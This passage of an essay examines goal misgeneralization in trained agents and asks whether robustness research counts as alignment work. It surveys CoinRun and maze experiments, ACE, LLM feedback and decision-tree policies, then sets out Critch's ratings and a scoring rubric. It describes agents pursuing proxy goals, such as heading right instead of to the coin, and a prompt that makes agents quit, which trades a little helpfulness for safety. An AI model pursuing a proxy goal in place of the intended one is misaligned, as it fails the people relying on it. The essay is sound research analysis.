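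The method also needs a list of candidate rewards that includes something close to the right one, and its experiments used only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the restriction to weighted sums and allows any set of intended rewards for which the probabilities can be approximated. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same inference, followed by a choice of actions whose reward varies little across the plausible goals. A standard trained policy does neither step, so engineers would have to build the calculation around it and record which training situations the reward was meant for.

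### Recognizing when to ask

A robot that asks for help needs a way to recognize when it has a reason to ask. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues studied this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on ordinary levels, with the coin at the far end, and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 of the random-coin levels. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

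At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the agent's preferred action, and set the thresholds using its behaviour on ordinary levels. All five led to better results than never asking. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin, and mostly asked at the far wall, after it had gone past the coin. This makes sense if its goal was to go right, because it could keep going past the coin and was stuck only when it reached the wall and the level didn't end.

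Trinh and colleagues then used Deep-SVDD, a method for detecting images that differ from those in training. It worked better with the agent's internal features than with the raw image, in which the coin takes up very few pixels. Even so, it did no better than asking the expert for help at random moments, which clearly beat all five measures of uncertainty. The researchers suspect that the random requests came earlier in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

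To see how much the timing could improve, they trained two controllers on the altered levels to decide when the expert should take over. Both far outperformed the other methods, but engineers could rarely train such controllers in practice because they would need the new setting in advance. The controller that received the screen image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's internal features called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. Coins often lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a controller that couldn't detect them.

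Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin. This fits the earlier finding that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates in CoinRun. A detector can't use information that is missing from its inputs, so a robot that learned to ignore the colour of pallets might be unable to detect that the blue one had moved.

A detector can also fail when the information is present. Suppose it checks whether each object in the warehouse resembles something from training. If someone swaps the blue and red pallets, the detector misses the change, because the pallets and the door are all familiar and only their arrangement is new. An unfamiliar lamp may trigger the detector by changing most of the image, although the lamp has nothing to do with the destination.

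In sim-to-real transfer, engineers may want an alarm about unfamiliar lighting or floors because the robot's skills might fail there. To help with goals, the same detector must represent where the pallets stand relative to the door and flag changes in that position. Someone who knows the right destination must also respond to the alarm. Trinh and colleagues' expert had trained on the altered levels, so it had already learned what to do about the coin.

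Some of the same researchers ran follow-up experiments on the cheese maze as well as CoinRun. Sophisticated detectors again did poorly, and the simple rule of asking for help once a level had taken a long time did better. That rule suits a game in which lost time is the only harm. A robot that delivers a parcel to the wrong pallet finishes on time, so it would not ask for help under this rule.

The group also proved, in a mathematical model with irreversible mistakes, that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often. With language-model agents, they tested quitting instead of asking. Adding a prompt that told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm raised its safety score by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered its helpfulness score by 0.03. But this depends on the agent recognizing that an action might be harmful, which it may not do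 when delivering to the wrong pallet, because that looks much like any other delivery.

### Keeping more than one goal in play

Instead of settling on a goal in training and looking for signs that it was wrong, an agent could keep several goals that fit the training data. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied this idea with an algorithm called ACE:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels and records which images came with a reward and which did not.
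2. It explores 50 altered levels, moving mainly to the right, and saves images from the first 50 steps of each. It receives no rewards there.
3. ACE compares the new images with the old ones and produces two possible rewards that both fit the original data. One is high at the right-hand end of the level, the other when the agent reaches the coin.
4. The agent shows a person one image that scores highly on each, and the person picks the right one.
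5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on altered levels, using the chosen reward.

The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent that received no human choice and maximized the average of the two rewards. For comparison, they used the standard CoinRun agent and a program that always moves right and sometimes jumps. They tested the agents on 50,000 altered levels.

| Agent | Extra information | Levels where it got the coin |
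|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | Images from altered levels | 65.42% |
| ACE | Images from altered levels and one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the simple program by less than four percentage points, a margin it could have gained just by avoiding monsters and pits. ACE beat the program by about 16 points. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

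The paper's subtitle is "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", but ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It also had information that the standard agent lacked. The images from altered levels had no rewards attached, but they included distinguishing situations because they showed coins away from the wall. If the coin had been at the end in all 50 levels, ACE would have had no evidence that its two rewards could differ. The standard agent also got no practice on altered levels, although 100,000 steps is very little compared with the 200 million in its original training. Outsiders can't easily check how ACE generates its hypotheses, because the algorithm is proprietary.

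The average of two rewards is useful only when the agent can do reasonably well on both. In CoinRun, the agent can often collect the coin on its way to the end. But a parcel can't go to both the blue pallet and the pallet by the door, so the average reward is one half for either delivery. The prudent robot would have no reason to prefer either pallet and would need the person to choose.

In sim-to-real transfer, engineers often collect unlabelled images from the real building before deployment to improve a robot's vision. These images could also help with the robot's goal, but only if they include the rearranged pallets and the algorithm produces the right goal as one of its hypotheses. A person could then identify the right goal with a single answer. This is far less work than labelling every image, but the result comes from one game with two obvious candidate goals, and a real warehouse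 could have many more.

### Feedback from a language model

Before the robot reaches the real building, a language model can suggest what might go wrong there. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this with the mouse and the cheese. They paused training after two-thirds of its 75 million steps and gave GPT-4 Turbo descriptions of the mazes and the paths the mouse had taken. In 80% of their queries, the model identified that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.

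The researchers followed its suggestion and ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere, but didn't train it there. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of paths and chose one from each. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders, because it tended to choose whichever path came second. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it for the rest of the mouse's training, in the original mazes.

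The result depended on how much the cheese moved in those mazes. The researchers confined it to regions of different sizes around the upper right corner. The method improved test reward for seven sizes, with the largest gain at size 4, and made no difference for three others, including size 1. The new reward model could penalize a mouse for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but in the size-1 mazes the cheese was always in the corner, so the intended goal and the proxy were indistinguishable.

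GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, but it correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A current model would probably be a better judge, but that wouldn't help with size 1 as long as the mouse kept training only in mazes where the two goals agreed. The researchers also stated in the prompt that the mouse should get to the cheese, so the model didn't have to discover the intended goal.

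Robot engineers could use a language model in the same way to list physical conditions missing from a simulator. To learn about the robot's goal, they would have to describe the task to the model and ask what else the robot might be pursuing, then test or train the robot in scenes based on its answers.

### Policies that people can read

If people could read a policy, they might find the wrong goal without guessing which test would expose it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a case in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The opposing paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can do well by learning to place its own paddle based on the opponent's position instead of the ball's. It would play badly against an opponent that moved differently.

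Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a policy as a decision tree. The tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the situation. The tree that people read is the one that controls the agent, whereas other methods train a neural network and then copy its behaviour into a tree, which can act differently from the network.

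Marton used it in a small grid world where the agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal. The lava and the goal were in the same places in every training run, and the agent solved the task consistently. But its tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. When Marton moved the lava and the goal, the agent got stuck. After he retrained it with both in random places, it could reach the goal in the changed worlds, and the new tree included rules for recognizing the goal and moving onto it.

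Marton calls the first result goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck isn't clearly pursuing anything, so "capability failure" might be a better term. Either way, the tree revealed the problem before the agent encountered a changed environment. A readable policy could also reveal problems with sim-to-real transfer, such as a rule that makes a robot scrape along walls to exploit an error in the simulated physics. To judge the goal, the reader also has to know what the robot should be doing. Marton fixed the agent by randomizing the positions of the goal and the lava, which the tree had shown was necessary.

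The trees in Marton's control tasks had about 50 nodes on average, few enough for a person to read. They matched a neural network on some tasks but scored far lower on others. In a simulated Moon landing, the tree scored −57 and the network 241. The tests in the grid world tree were also easy to understand, because each one checked whether a certain object was in a certain square. A tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels in a warehouse robot's camera image might be no easier to understand than a neural network.

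## How to count robustness research as alignment research

Robotics labs publish sim-to-real research because they want robots that work. Anyone estimating how much alignment research would happen without people trying to make AI safe has to decide whether to count those papers. That depends on how much a paper helps people detect or correct a wrong goal, and on whether its researchers would have done the work anyway.

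### Robustness on lists of safety problems

Safety researchers have long treated robustness as one of their problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, includes robustness to distributional shift among its five research problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, divides safety research into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Under that division, a paper that helps a robot cope with slippery floors is safety research but not alignment research.

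Hendrycks later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that he and his colleagues wrote the 2021 list for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk. His post describes adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a system) as already well known among machine-learning researchers, and many other areas as extremely neglected. A problem's place on the list shows that Hendrycks and his colleagues thought it mattered for safety, but not that it needs people with safety motives to work on it.

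The word "alignment" is also ambiguous. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) divides alignment into "intent alignment", which is getting an AI system to try to do what a person or institution wants, and "impact alignment", which is getting it to succeed. A warehouse robot that drops a parcel on the way to the right office has failed only at impact alignment. An estimate based on impact alignment would include nearly all robotics research, even work on better gearboxes, so an estimate of work on goals needs to use intent alignment.

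### Critch's ratings

Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Earlier in 2020, he and David Krueger had published a report on how 29 research directions relate to existential risk (CHAI, 2020). In his post, he scored ten existing research areas for their relevance to "existential safety", or preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction.

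Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. "Helpfulness" reflects what the research is likely to be good for once anyone can use it, including people with no interest in safety. "Educational value" is what a safety-motivated researcher would gain by learning about the area. "Neglect" is how far an area's technical progress falls short of what he thinks it needs, regardless of how much attention it gets. The table shows five of the ten areas, with scores out of 10.

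| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Critch gives two reasons for the low helpfulness score. He expects progress on robustness mostly to help companies deploy more AI sooner. He also thinks that researchers in the area seldom reflect at length on society and human values, which leaves the field "collectively blind" to the consequences of what it helps to build. On neglect, he expects companies always to have a reason to pay for robustness, because they can't sell products that stop working when conditions change. He makes a partial exception for reinforcement learning,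 where he thinks robustness was somewhat neglected and became less so partly because the field of AI safety grew. Some robustness research may therefore have been done because of concerns about safety.

Critch gives robustness a 1, the same score he gives preference learning, which tries to work out what people want, so the score doesn't imply that robustness isn't alignment. He says about half his motivation for writing the post was concern that alignment, as researchers usually pursue it, is inadequate for existential safety because it concentrates on one person and one AI system. His neglect scores are more useful for the estimate because they concern what gets done without help.

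Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed the first reason in the comments. He took Critch to assume that companies release a product when its reliability reaches a fixed level, so that research only changes the release date. He thought companies were more likely to weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

Suppose a robot starts with zero reliability and zero speed and gains one point of each per year. Research now gives it a head start of two points of reliability. If the company releases the robot when reliability reaches 5, the release moves from year 5 to year 3 and the robot is no more reliable than before. If the company waits until reliability and speed add up to 10, the release moves from year 5 to year 4, and the robot has a reliability of 6 and a speed of 4 instead of 5 and 5.

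Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor seems roughly correct to him. He and Christiano are both relying on their impressions of how companies behave, and those impressions don't show what happens to a wrong goal. If the company measures reliability only on parcels for the east bay, the extra points come from better grip and steering. A robot that ignores labels then reaches customers sooner on both models, and on Christiano's it also has better skills.

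Christiano's other argument bears more directly on goals. Critch thinks it is important to ask how people can know that an operation will be safe a million times in a changing setting if it was safe the first 1,000 times in a controlled one, and he values robustness research as education because it helps with that question. Christiano answered that this is more or less the whole aim of the field, which tries to ensure that a system keeps some property P when people can test for P only during training. This is the problem of goal misgeneralization if P is "takes each parcel to the address on its label", but not if P is "stays upright". Christiano is right that the general problem covers both, but each experiment has to pick a property, and sim-to-real experiments have mostly picked ones like staying upright.

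### Who did the work

Researchers motivated by safety ran the first experiments on goal misgeneralization. AI Safety Camp and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, funded Langosco and colleagues, and the camp's organizers brought most of the group together. Lee Sharkey, one of the group, also received money from the Long Term Future Fund and Germany's national research foundation. Krueger joined after the first public version and contributed the idea of defining the failure through agents and devices. The paper cites the 2021 list of unsolved problems to explain why this kind of failure matters.

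The researchers' question was motivated by safety, but they adapted most of their games from Procgen, a test bed from ordinary machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues had built it to study how efficiently agents learn and how well their skills generalize.

Environment design has a more complicated history. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimizing worst-case regret in 1951. Dennis and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in 2020. Dennis's coauthors included Critch and Stuart Russell, both prominent in AI safety, and the roboticist Sergey Levine. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, researchers promoted the method as a way to build a curriculum of increasingly hard tasks and to make skills generalize better. Abdel Sadek's group, which included Krueger and Dennis, then applied it to goals in 2025.

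This is poor evidence about what would happen without safety researchers, because they were involved at both stages. It's also hard to say what motivated them at the first stage, since Critch co-wrote the 2020 paper in the same year that he rated robustness 1 out of 10. The 2025 work, in turn, relies on robotics. Abdel Sadek and colleagues support their assumption that engineers can train an agent in rare situations by pointing to simulators, several of which came out of sim-to-real research.

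The robot-instruction studies of 2026 look much more like independent discovery. Fang and colleagues attribute their robots' failures to "vision shortcuts" and to an imbalance between images and text that researchers already knew from systems that answer questions about pictures. They adapted their remedy from a technique for image generators. They never mention goal misgeneralization in their main text, and they thank only the reviewers and area chairs in their acknowledgements. Jiang and colleagues don't mention it in their main text either. Other robotics papers use the same vocabulary. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) places the failures beside earlier work on shortcut learning in robot policies, and *APT* (2026) discusses ways to prevent "visual shortcut learning".

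The one visible link to the alignment community is the logit lens, which Jiang and colleagues adapted. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 on LessWrong, a site where many alignment researchers post. The original shows what a language model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Jiang and colleagues did the same for a robot's movements and found that changing the instruction changed these intermediate predictions, even when the robot still went for the wrong object.

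Citations can't prove that the roboticists had never heard of goal misgeneralization, but shortcut learning, a closely related idea, is enough to explain how they got there. Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues both cite a 2020 paper on shortcut learning by Geirhos and colleagues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, but with the emphasis on a shortcut reward rather than a shortcut policy.

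If the discovery was independent, safety motives led researchers to ask the question perhaps five years earlier and to produce definitions and theorems that the robotics papers lack. Roboticists have practical reasons to study it too. Fang and colleagues warn of risks to both "safety and usability", and customers don't want a robot that fetches the wrong cup. But commercial pressure works best on failures that customers notice quickly, so a company has less reason to look for a conflict that comes up once in 10,000 deliveries.

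### Three questions to ask of a paper

The label "robustness" is too broad to decide whether a paper helps with goals. Its experiments are a better guide, and three questions cover most of what matters:

1. Do the tests include situations where a plausible proxy conflicts with the intended goal?
2. Do the results separate failing at the right task from succeeding at the wrong one?
3. Does the method use evidence about the intended goal, such as instructions, corrections, or rewards in situations where the goals conflict?

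Sobanbabu and colleagues' work on legged robots is a reasonable example of physics research. Their measurements of the real robot provide no evidence about what people want. The walking and tilting tests include commands, so they could catch some cases of a robot ignoring instructions, but the fixed jumps could not. The researchers report how far each movement was from its target, and either a slipping foot or an ignored command could cause that error.

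Environment design shows why the questions should be asked of each paper rather than each method. The 2020 and 2025 papers both use methods that search for high-regret situations, but only the 2025 paper tests which goal the agents pursue. It should therefore get nearly all of the credit for work on goals, although it couldn't have existed in this form without the 2020 paper.

| Paper | Goals conflict in the tests? | Separates failures? | Evidence about the goal? | Visible safety motive? |
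|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobanbabu and colleagues | Only through varied commands | No | Only the usual commands and rewards | No |
| Dennis and colleagues | Not by design | No | Only the usual reward | Unclear |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Rewards in rare conflicts | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | Mostly | Instructions and extra demonstrations | Not about alignment |

The second question needs the most care, because a paper can separate kinds of failure without separating goal misgeneralization from capability failure. *RoboThink* (2026) distinguishes a "wrong goal" from a "wrong execution", but its wrong goal comes from an instruction that isn't what the user wants, and the robot may be following that instruction perfectly. The paper is still useful for showing that a corrected instruction may come too late. When a trained policy received the right task after it had begun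 the wrong one, it completed the right one in only 7% of runs.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) sorts the failures of two robot policies on 90 unfamiliar tasks into task misunderstanding, perception failure, poor planning over several steps, and movements of the wrong size. Task misunderstanding accounted for about half of the failed instructions and perception failure for about a quarter. If a robot takes a can when someone asks for the milk, the paper counts this as a perception failure. But that label alone doesn't show whether the robot mistook the can for the milk or had learned to take the can in that scene whatever anyone asks for.

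A paper can be useful without passing all three tests. One that passes only the first would still reveal that something is wrong. A paper that passes only the third, by adding human corrections to a robot's training, might fix a wrong goal without anyone noticing that the goal had been wrong.

### Counting all of it, or none of it

Counting every robustness paper as alignment research would include work that doesn't change a model's goals, and sometimes work that makes matters worse, since a model can use better skills to pursue a wrong goal. The word "robust" can also mislead. Fang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.4% of trials on one set of familiar tasks with instructions and 98.2% without them. This would count as excellent tolerance of missing input on a conventional robustness test, but the model did well without the instructions because it hardly used them.

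In another experiment, they fine-tuned π<sub>0.5</sub> with some instructions randomly left out, as is common when training image generators, so that a single network could supply both movements for their guidance method. On one set of tasks with new instructions, the share of trials in which the robot touched the named object fell from 39.3% to 9.5%. Training with missing instructions had apparently made the network rely on instructions less.

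Counting none of this work is also wrong, because it would leave out Fang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, who measured a goal-like failure on real robots. Fang and colleagues also reduced it. Jiang and colleagues propose that policies should follow valid changes in what the user wants, even when these conflict with the behaviour the scene favours, which is a standard an alignment researcher could have written. Langosco and colleagues call existing work on generalization "largely complementary" to theirs. Physics research deserves a little credit as well, because a test of a robot's goal is hard to interpret if the robot falls over during the test.

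For a numerical estimate, each paper could get a weight r for how much it helps with goal misgeneralization and a probability q that it would have appeared without safety motives, and its contribution would be r × q. Langosco and colleagues' paper has a high r but probably a low q, while a typical sim-to-real paper has a very small r and a q near 1.

There are so many sim-to-real papers that a small error in r can greatly change the total. With invented numbers, 20 instruction papers with r = 0.8 and q = 0.95 contribute about 15. A thousand physics papers with q = 1 contribute 50 if r is 0.05, but only 5 if r is 0.005, and nobody can judge r that finely. Adding up papers also assumes that each one brings something new. If the floor varies across a thousand papers but the pallet always stays in the same place, the last 999 provide almost no further evidence about where the robot is trying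 to go. It would be safer to count the different goal conflicts researchers have tested, and to record whether anyone needed a safety motive to test each one.
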